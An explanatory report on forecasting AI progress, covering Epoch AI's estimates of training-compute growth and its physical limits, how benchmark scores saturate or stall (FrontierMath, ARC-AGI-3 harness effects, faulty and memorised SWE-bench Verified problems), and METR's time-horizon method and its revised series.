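Epoch gives each record a 90% confidence range, which extends a factor of 3 either way for "Confident" records, 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". Its estimate for GPT-4, 2e25 FLOP, is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. If compute grows 4 times a year, an error of a factor of 3 equals about ten months of growth, and an error of a factor of 31 equals two and a half years. A slope fitted to dozens of models is much less uncertain than any single estimate, provided the errors are independent and do not drift over time.

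### The fitted growth rate

In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI fitted exponential curves to the training compute of several groups of models, including "notable" and "frontier" models. Notable models are those with many citations, record scores, historical importance or wide use. Frontier models were among the ten largest by training compute when they were released.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
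|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
| Notable | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8 |
| Frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 |
| Frontier | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 |

Epoch AI summarised the growth in training compute as 4 to 5 times a year, a doubling time of five to six months. By September 2026, its estimate for frontier language models since 2020 was roughly 5 times a year, with an interval of 4 to 6.

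Growth in frontier training compute slowed around 2018. Epoch compared a simple exponential with a piecewise exponential and a hyperbolic curve, which describes superexponential growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. On the Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better, the piecewise curve scored 202, the simple exponential 222 and the hyperbolic curve 262. In the data for all notable models, none of the alternatives reliably beat the simple exponential. The frontier comparison leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used exceptional amounts of compute in 2017. Including them lowers the growth rate after 2018 to 3.3 times a year.

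Epoch found that growth slowed from one constant rate to a lower one. This does not imply a ceiling, and Epoch did not test a logistic curve. Epoch tentatively suggests that until about 2018 researchers were using far less compute than they could have, so their use grew quickly as they caught up. Runs beyond about 1e22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to expand. Language models went through a similar change around 2020, when they caught up with the largest models in the rest of the field.

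Epoch also tested the trend on later models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, took 3e23 FLOP. Growth of 4 times a year from there predicts 1e25 for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and growth of 5 times a year predicts 3e25. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2e25, which is between the two. This is only partly a test on held-out data, because Epoch derived the growth rates from a period that includes GPT-4. Using only models released before GPT-3, Epoch got growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Those rates predict between about 8e24 and 7e25 for GPT-4. That range includes Epoch's estimate, but its top is about nine times its bottom after less than three years.

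### From GPT-4 to Grok 4, and on to 2030

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP. That is 25 times GPT-4's compute, 28 months later, so the growth per year is

25^(12/28) ≈ 4.0

If either estimate were off by a factor of 3, this rate would change to about 2.5 or 6.4, so its agreement with Epoch's fit is reassuring but weak evidence.

If the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing fourfold a year from Grok 4, it will reach 2e27 FLOP in July 2026, 3e28 in July 2028 and 5e29 in July 2030. With threefold annual growth it would reach 1.2e29 in July 2030, and with fivefold growth it would reach 1.6e30.

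Public data cannot yet confirm the 2026 figure. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, fourteen months after its release. A chart of known runs would therefore level off after Grok 4, although this may reflect secrecy more than a real plateau. According to Epoch AI's *AI Models*, the database depends on what companies and researchers make public, and a summary can also lag behind the data.

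The hardware for a larger run has probably arrived. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* says that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2026, enough to train a model with about 4e27 FLOP. It estimates that the raw speed of frontier training systems grew about 3.55 times a year between 2022 and 2026. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3 times a year. Both rates are a little below 4 times a year, but training compute can grow faster than cluster capacity if runs also get longer.

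### Signs of a bend, or of a change in meaning

GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke a pattern in which each whole-numbered GPT model used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. It probably used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Developers train models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, developers refine its behaviour, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. Until recently, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found post-training methods that could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training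 and $2 million of post-training now performs as well as one that previously needed $200 million of pre-training and the same post-training. OpenAI could therefore improve its model faster by scaling up post-training than by scaling up pre-training.

Epoch expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training compute in eight months, and any further growth would enlarge the whole run. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. It also thought that shortages of good training data or practice tasks could prevent a return to trend, and that any return might not last long. The prediction is hard to check without a published compute figure for GPT-6.

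The same analysis found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its compute, whereas growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied it by 56. Both findings can hold because Epoch's frontier series follows the largest models, which are not always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, was much larger than GPT-4 but did not clearly outperform its competitors. Over those years, a curve fitted to the compute of the best models would have shown a sharp slowdown, while one fitted to the largest models would have shown hardly any.

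Epoch's series also covers only the final training run, which is a small part of a developer's research spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclose their spending in stock-market filings. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. These are shares of spending, and final runs' share of operations could be higher because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

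A developer can enlarge its final run by moving compute away from experiments, or shrink it while total research compute grows. OpenAI appears to have shrunk its final run in 2025. Its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, but GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's. It is also becoming harder to define what counts as part of a run. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute belongs in the small model's total.

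OpenAI's total computing capacity shows no such dip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip and estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is about 17-fold growth in two years, or 4-fold a year. About half of the 2025 capacity went to inference (running finished models for users). Research's share was smaller in 2025 than in 2024, so research compute grew more slowly than the total.

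Quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity grew roughly 6-fold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but their growth has slowed to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch found hints of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Compute spending also grew fast, though at slightly lower rates, according to figures from November 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put the growth at 4 times a year for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. These figures do not show how much went to training, so they cannot fill the gap in the series after Grok 4.

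### Limits set by money, chips and power

Training compute is a physical input, so it cannot keep growing 4-fold a year forever, whatever curve fits the past. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $500 million. At 2.4-fold growth a year, a run would cost $40 billion in 2030 and more than $3 trillion in 2035, about France's annual GDP.

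Chip supply sets a similar limit. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. If its compute kept growing fourfold a year while world capacity grew 2.5-fold, its share would grow 1.6-fold a year and reach 100% during 2030. OpenAI's growth must slow before then unless chip production speeds up. The compute used for final training runs could grow faster than the company's total for a while by taking a larger share of it. But going from 10% to all of research compute would be only a tenfold increase, or 20 months of growth at the present rate.

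Compute growth from longer training runs will also end. Since 2018, the number of chips per run has grown 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold, according to Epoch AI, which together make training compute grow 3.6-fold a year. Developers will not want a run to last for years, because better methods would overtake it before it finished. If runs stopped getting longer and the other two factors kept growing at the same rates, compute growth would fall to 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI has suggested that this could slow compute growth after 2027, unless developers compensate with more chips. On a logarithmic chart, the slowdown would look like the bend of a logistic curve, but growth would settle at a new constant rate.

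Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated a separate limit from the supply of each input. The last column of the table gives the years in which the fourfold trend, extended from Grok 4, would reach the low and high ends of each range.

| Constraint | Largest run feasible by 2030 (FLOP) | Trend reaches this range |
|---|---|---|
| Power, across several US sites | 2e28 to 2e30 | 2028–2031 |
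| Chip manufacturing | 1e29 to 5e30 | 2029–2032 |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 | 2028–2034 |
| Delays in passing signals between chips | 3e30 to 1e32 | 2031–2034 |

Epoch concluded that a training run of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first limit reached. Epoch estimated the power needed from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4e25 FLOP and 27 megawatts (MW) to train. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected chips to become 4 times as energy-efficient, a simpler number format to halve the power needed, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1 405B, or 6 gigawatts (GW).

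Epoch expected the US to have about 30 GW of data-centre capacity for AI in 2030, of which one company might use 26%, or 8 GW, for a single training run. Its range for this supply was 2 to 45 GW. In April 2025, Epoch projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 GW and cost $200 billion, as reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

The ceiling in these estimates is very uncertain, but the date when the trend would reach it is much less so. The high end of the power range is 100 times the low end, but a trend that grows fourfold each year crosses that range in a little over three years. This is the advantage of taking the ceiling from outside the data. The dates in the table are still rough, because supply will keep growing after 2030 and trends usually slow before they hit a limit.

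Epoch AI's 2030 estimate covered what was feasible and largely left out whether companies would choose to pay for it. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute growth was likely to slow soon, because investors unsure of their returns would rather spend in steps and check the revenue after each, and because larger projects take longer to build. But Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concluded that exponential growth would probably continue to 2030 in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy. It listed changes in investor sentiment, regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons the trend might break. The two publications differ mainly on investment. Epoch's work consistently finds enough physical supply for several more years of growth, though not for much more than a decade.

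### How slower compute would slow capability

Whether a bend in compute becomes a bend in capability depends on how one relates to the other. The most explicit treatment is by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They model METR's time horizon, Y, as a function of training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

Y = F(A·C)

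Better algorithms come from experiments, which use compute as well. In the model, A grows at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute, with a constant of proportionality λ/β. Suppose also that F is a power law, so that multiplying A·C by any factor x multiplies Y by x^γ. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, then

growth rate of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of total research compute

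The growth rates here are slopes on a logarithmic axis, so halving the growth rate of compute means that compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling. The growth rate of the time horizon would then halve too. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite 0.95 for λ/β. Those values give the following doubling times.

| Growth of research compute per year | Growth of time horizon per year | Doubling time of time horizon |
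|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3.4× | 6.8 months |
| 2.5× | 2.3× | 10 months |
| 2× | 1.8× | 14 months |
| 1.5× | 1.4× | 23 months |

The top row comes close to the seven-month doubling time that METR found for 2019 to 2025. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years are related by a power law, even if neither affects the other. For better evidence, Whitfill and colleagues studied two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share the same algorithms. They estimated the models' time horizons mostly from benchmark scores. On logarithmic axes, a common slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they adjusted for some models having too little data for their size.

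Whitfill and colleagues then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that the 2029–2030 growth rate would continue afterwards. On these assumptions, an AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80% of the time is delayed by seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown.

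The largest models in the two families fell slightly below the straight line, which suggests that returns to compute may be diminishing. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the fit improved and the projected delays grew, from two years to seven for a one-week time horizon. They call the evidence limited because it comes from two families.

The strongest assumption is that compute alone limits research on algorithms. It rules out a future in which AI systems speed up their own development without more chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If compute growth halved while staff numbers kept rising, time-horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. In its own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR also expected limits on compute to slow time-horizon growth somewhat, with more work on algorithms partly offsetting this.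 METR thought substantial automation of AI research was likely once time horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed up growth.

The model's input is total research compute, so a smaller final training run need not slow capability growth. GPT-5 is consistent with this, since it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks while OpenAI's research spending rose. A forecaster who sees final runs levelling off should therefore check total research compute before predicting a slowdown in capability growth.

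In this model, the time horizon would keep growing without limit even if compute reached a hard ceiling. With a constant supply of compute, experiments would continue to produce better algorithms, but each proportional improvement would take longer than the last. The time horizon would then grow as a power of time, with ever longer doubling times. Both curves would bend on a logarithmic chart, but only compute would follow an S-curve.

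## Benchmark scores, which cannot pass 100%

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems, and its score is usually the percentage of tasks a system gets right. Forecasters know the ceiling of a benchmark in advance, unlike that of training compute, but they cannot infer from this limit how soon AI systems will reach it. For example, a logistic curve fitted to past scores on one of the hardest mathematics tests would have missed by more than 20 points within four months.

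### Steady ability, curved scores

Exam designers often use item response theory, a statistical model that gives each question a difficulty b and each test-taker an ability θ. In the simplest version, the chance of a right answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^(b − θ))

which is one half when ability equals difficulty. On a test of uniform difficulty, steadily rising ability therefore traces a logistic curve.

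Real tests mix easy and hard questions, so the expected score is an average of many logistic curves with different inflection points. The table shows expected scores on three tests as ability rises by 2 units a year. All questions on the first test have difficulty 5, those on the second are spread evenly from difficulty 0 to 10, and those on the third are split equally between difficulty 0 and difficulty 10.

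| Year | Ability | All questions equally hard | Difficulty spread evenly | Half easy, half very hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.7% | 6.9% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 4.7% | 21.3% | 44.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 26.9% | 40.2% | 49.2% |
| 5 | 6 | 73.1% | 59.8% | 50.8% |
| 6 | 8 | 95.3% | 78.7% | 55.9% |
| 7 | 10 | 99.3% | 93.1% | 75.0% |
| 8 | 12 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 94.0% |

When all questions are equally hard, the score rises by 46 points in one year, with no unusual change in ability. When difficulty is spread evenly, the score gains about 19 points a year through the middle of the range and looks like a straight line. When half the questions are easy and half very hard, the score sits at about 50% in years 4 and 5, then reaches 75% two years later. An observer could easily mistake that plateau for the end of progress.

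If a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, the log-odds of a score S, ln(S/(1 − S)), rise linearly with ability, so ability can be estimated from the score. One more unit of ability raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 95% only to 98%. A gain of one percentage point therefore reflects a much larger gain in ability near 100% than near 50%. A perfect score would correspond to infinite ability, which in practice means that the test can no longer measure ability.

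### A logistic forecast for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of it. By May 2026, Google's AI co-mathematician, which coordinates several AI agents, had reached 48%. That figure comes from AgentWiki, an online encyclopedia, which took it from newsletters.

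With the ceiling fixed at 100%, two scores determine a logistic curve. A rise from 5% to 48% over ten months takes the log-odds from −2.94 to −0.08, an increase of 0.286 a month. Four more months at the same rate bring the log-odds to 1.07, or a score of 74%.

| Date | System | Score | Logistic curve through July 2025 and May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | 5% | 5% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 11% |
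| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 34% |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 48% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 74% |

The curve passes close to the two scores not used to fit it, one from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and one from its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. A forecaster in May 2026 would have had good reason to trust it. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September, a level the curve doesn't reach until June 2027. The score had risen from 48% in four months, with the log-odds increasing more than three times as fast as before.

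Epoch corrected the problem set in June 2026, so scores from before and after that month come from different versions of the test. Vellum, a software company, reproduces OpenAI's table of results on the corrected set, which lists 97.6% for Astra, 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 73.2% for its Claude Opus 5. These percentages match 40, 36 and 30 correct answers out of 41. Epoch had scored GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro on 48 problems.

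If the correction only removed seven problems that Google's system had failed, the system would have scored 23 out of 41, or 56%, and the curve would give a little over 80% for September. Corrected answers could have raised the older scores further, since a system gets no credit for solving a problem if the answer key is wrong. The correction may therefore explain a good part of the miss, but nobody can say how much without running the older systems on the new set.

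The record scores also mix single models, teams of agents and different numbers of attempts. Google's team of agents scored 48%, while its Gemini 3.1 Pro model alone scored 19%, so more than half of the 48% came from the arrangement of agents around the model. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in one run and eight across two runs.

Chance explains less of the forecast's error. If Google's system had solved three more problems or three fewer, the forecast for September would have been 80% or 67%, respectively.

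OpenAI's models may also have benefited from access to the test, since OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 in the older Tier 4. Epoch AI holds out the other 20. If access had helped, OpenAI's models should have done worse on the held-out problems. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the held-out problems and 25% of the others, a difference that Epoch did not find statistically significant. Astra missed only one problem in the corrected set, so it missed at most one of those Epoch still held out.

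### ARC-AGI and the software around the model

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI tests consist of abstract puzzles that need very little prior knowledge. When the foundation launched the second version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, the best public AI systems had single-digit scores. Eleven months later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. By then the foundation was preparing ARC-AGI-3, which replaces static puzzles with small games. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, without instructions. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions it takes.

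People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but when it came out in March 2026, the best score among leading AI systems was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

A logistic curve through the March and July scores gives about 66% for early September, within four points of the actual score, although the same method failed on FrontierMath. This is a single success chosen afterwards, and it holds for only one way of running the test.

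A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes the tasks to the model, returns the results of the model's actions and controls what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Developers can set how much reasoning a model does before it acts, and ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings.

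| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%, a wide enough spread to tell the settings apart, although the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, every setting scores within a few points of the ceiling, and the greatest effort does not produce the best score. Differences this small at the top of a test are not a sound basis for ranking.

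The foundation treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between developers because everyone gets the same minimal interface. It uses the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its developer's own memory features. Both are legitimate, but a trend line has to use scores from only one of them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison between 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.9% for Astra. The first score came from the Standard harness and the second from the Provider Adapter. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

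Other models also gained from better harnesses. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, and 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, says Opus 5 scored 99.95% in Strands' harness, against 30.16% on the leaderboard. Strands ran that test itself and was promoting its product, so the figure deserves less weight. But if it is even roughly right, a model that appeared far below the ceiling in July 2026 could already do nearly everything in the test.

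ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI systems to need many more actions than people on ARC-AGI-3, even in games they could finish, and had thought this difference would last. It measured human efficiency by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions on each level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Because scores are capped at 100%, Astra's 98.6% does not show how far it exceeded typical human efficiency.

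### False ceilings in SWE-bench

Scores on some benchmarks level off below 100% because the benchmarks contain accidental faults. The clearest case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source projects. The AI system receives the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and must write its own fix. It succeeds if the resulting code passes a set of automatic tests that the system cannot see.

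By early 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified had started to look like the top of an S-curve. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI therefore examined 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82.

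In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the repair. One problem's tests required a function called get_annotation, which the problem description did not mention, so a correct repair without it failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests checked all three although the description covered only one. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

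If no system could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best system's score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, which cut its distance from 100% by about a quarter but its distance from 83.6% by more than two thirds, from 8.7 points to 2.7. Ability may have been improving quickly even though the score rose by only a point a month.

That reading overstates the systems' ability, because the training data for some of them included the answers. Developers train models on the same public code from which SWE-bench takes its problems. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, with up to 15 exchanges per problem, and found that all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem text. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included details from the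 project's later release notes, which revealed a parameter that the hidden tests required.

Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the whole rise over the six months. An 80.9% score means that a system solved 404 or 405 problems. If all of these were sound, it solved 97% of the sound problems and had little room left to improve. If 31 of them were faulty ones that it passed from memory, it solved only 89%. Because a system can exceed the 83.6% ceiling through memory or lucky guesses, a score above it would be a reason for suspicion.

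OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test for its models' failures, but it published examples that other programmers can check. It also stopped reporting its own scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were also broken. If systems cannot pass those tasks, the highest score they can reach is about 70%.

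### What a flat score can mean

Benchmarks were saturating long before the current generation of AI systems. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott et al., 2022) collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in image and language processing. Scores on many approached saturation soon after release, while others stayed flat for a long time and then rose suddenly. The paper also found that many benchmarks never came into wide use, so a record can stay flat because few people are still trying to beat it. A test with half easy and half very hard questions produces a sudden rise after a flat stretch. A better method can also produce one, so the pattern alone does not identify the cause.

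To find the cause of a plateau, researchers need to look at the tasks that systems still fail. If those tasks are faulty, as most were in OpenAI's audit, the plateau comes from the test. If they are sound but much harder than the tasks systems already solve, the score may stay flat while ability rises. If progress has really slowed, the slowdown should appear on several unrelated tests at once, including tests where scores are still far from 100%, with the same harness used throughout. This is one reason to combine many tests into a single index.

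When scores are near the ceiling, even an audit cannot show how fast models are still improving. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored above 97% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as having saturated both. Later scores on the two tests would have looked almost the same whether progress had then stopped completely or doubled in speed.

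Harder tests still showed differences between models after that. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* reports results from Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%, Claude Opus 5.5 (released in September) 67.7% and Fable 5.2 74.2%, all with access to tools. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, Fable 5.2 led with 49.1%, against 42.8% for Astra. Developers choose which results to publish at a launch, so these figures are weak evidence about the pace of progress. They do show that the saturation of two tests did not mean a general plateau.

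Test makers respond to saturation by replacing the test, which creates another problem for curve fitting. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported on 17 November that the three leading models had scored 79, 78 and 75 on its new robotics test, a research preview, and that its staff were already adding harder tasks. A new test usually starts with low scores because its makers look for tasks that existing systems fail. ARC-AGI-3 started below 1% when the best systems had already passed 80% on ARC-AGI-2. Joining such records produces a series of S-curves, each starting near the bottom when the previous one is near its top. The drop between curves does not mean that ability fell. The steep climb that follows does not show that ability accelerated either, because in the model where ability grows steadily, a score on equally hard questions also climbed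 from 5% to 95% in three years.

Forecasts can predict that AI will solve a benchmark by a certain year instead of predicting its score in a given month. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extended the trends on existing benchmarks and concluded that AI would solve tests of scientific programming, formal mathematical proof and questions about biology experiments by 2030. With a deadline several years away, such a forecast can be right even if its estimate of the timing is far off. It can correctly predict when scores will approach 100%, but it gives little information about progress after that. METR's time horizon has no maximum, so it avoids this limit.

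## METR's time horizon for software tasks

METR measures a model's time horizon by how long a skilled person needs for a task, so the metric has no maximum. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to "at least 16 hours" for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, or nearly 15 doublings. The second figure is a lower bound because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the model.

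### From passes and failures to a trend line

Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, such as writing a script that converts data by rules the programmer must infer from examples, which takes 56 minutes. The other seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each.

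METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks while being timed, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. The professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable timing. Each AI model, connected to software that lets it run commands, tried each task about eight times, and METR scored each attempt as a pass or a failure.

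The first stage of the analysis turns one model's passes and failures into a horizon. METR assumes that the chance of success on a task of length t is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

and finds the values of h and β that best match the results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, with h at 60 minutes and β at 0.86, the model should pass 77% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. This is the item response model that exam designers use, with the logarithm of human time in place of a question's difficulty.

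The formula is a logistic function of task length, not time. It describes how one model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's charts label it a "logistic fit", which a reader could easily mistake for a claim that AI progress follows an S-curve.

Time enters in the second stage, where METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date:

ln h = a + b × release date

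The doubling time is ln 2/b. The first stage treats each model separately and ignores its release date, so it does not force the horizons to grow exponentially.

Any single horizon is quite uncertain, but METR trusts the slope of the trend more because the errors are largely shared across models. If the one-hour tasks in the collection happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, which raises the line without changing its slope. An error in the slope also matters much more to a distant forecast than an error in the level. In METR's example, OpenAI's o1 has a horizon of 39 minutes, and the doubling time is 218 days. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is eight doublings away, or 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would slip by 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would slip by 4.8 years.

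### The curves METR considered

METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon for 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025. The fit gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240, and accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A straight line fitted to the horizon in minutes and a hyperbolic curve both matched the data poorly.

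METR also considered a double exponential and a logistic curve over time, but argued that with only 12 models and a two-parameter curve that already fit closely, extra parameters would be more likely to overfit than to improve the forecast. In the appendix, METR adds that without evidence that a logistic curve is levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". The inflection point is equally hard to predict.

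METR gives a slightly different reason on its regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. There it calls the logistic "a poor fit" because growth has shown no sign of slowing. Taken literally, this is wrong, since the best logistic always fits at least as well as the best exponential. METR then gives a sounder reason, that small differences in early data produce very different ceilings.

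The paper also gives a reason to expect faster growth instead of a plateau. An AI that could do everything human experts can, with at least a 50% success rate on tasks of every length, would have an infinite 50% horizon. If anyone ever builds such a system, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The measure itself therefore has no upper limit, but developers may never build such a system, and a shortage of compute could slow the trend first.

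METR's trend line, extended forward, reached a one-month horizon in about mid-2029. The 80% interval was about two years wide but covered only measurement error. METR said most of its uncertainty came from possible changes in the trend and doubts about how well the tasks represent real work.

### The revised series

METR (2026) revised its measurements in January 2026. It enlarged the collection to 228 tasks, raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models.

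| Model | Horizon, original tasks (minutes) | Horizon, revised tasks (minutes) | 95% interval, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The models themselves had not changed, but the early horizons fell and the later ones rose, which made the recent trend steeper.

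| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year at the revised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

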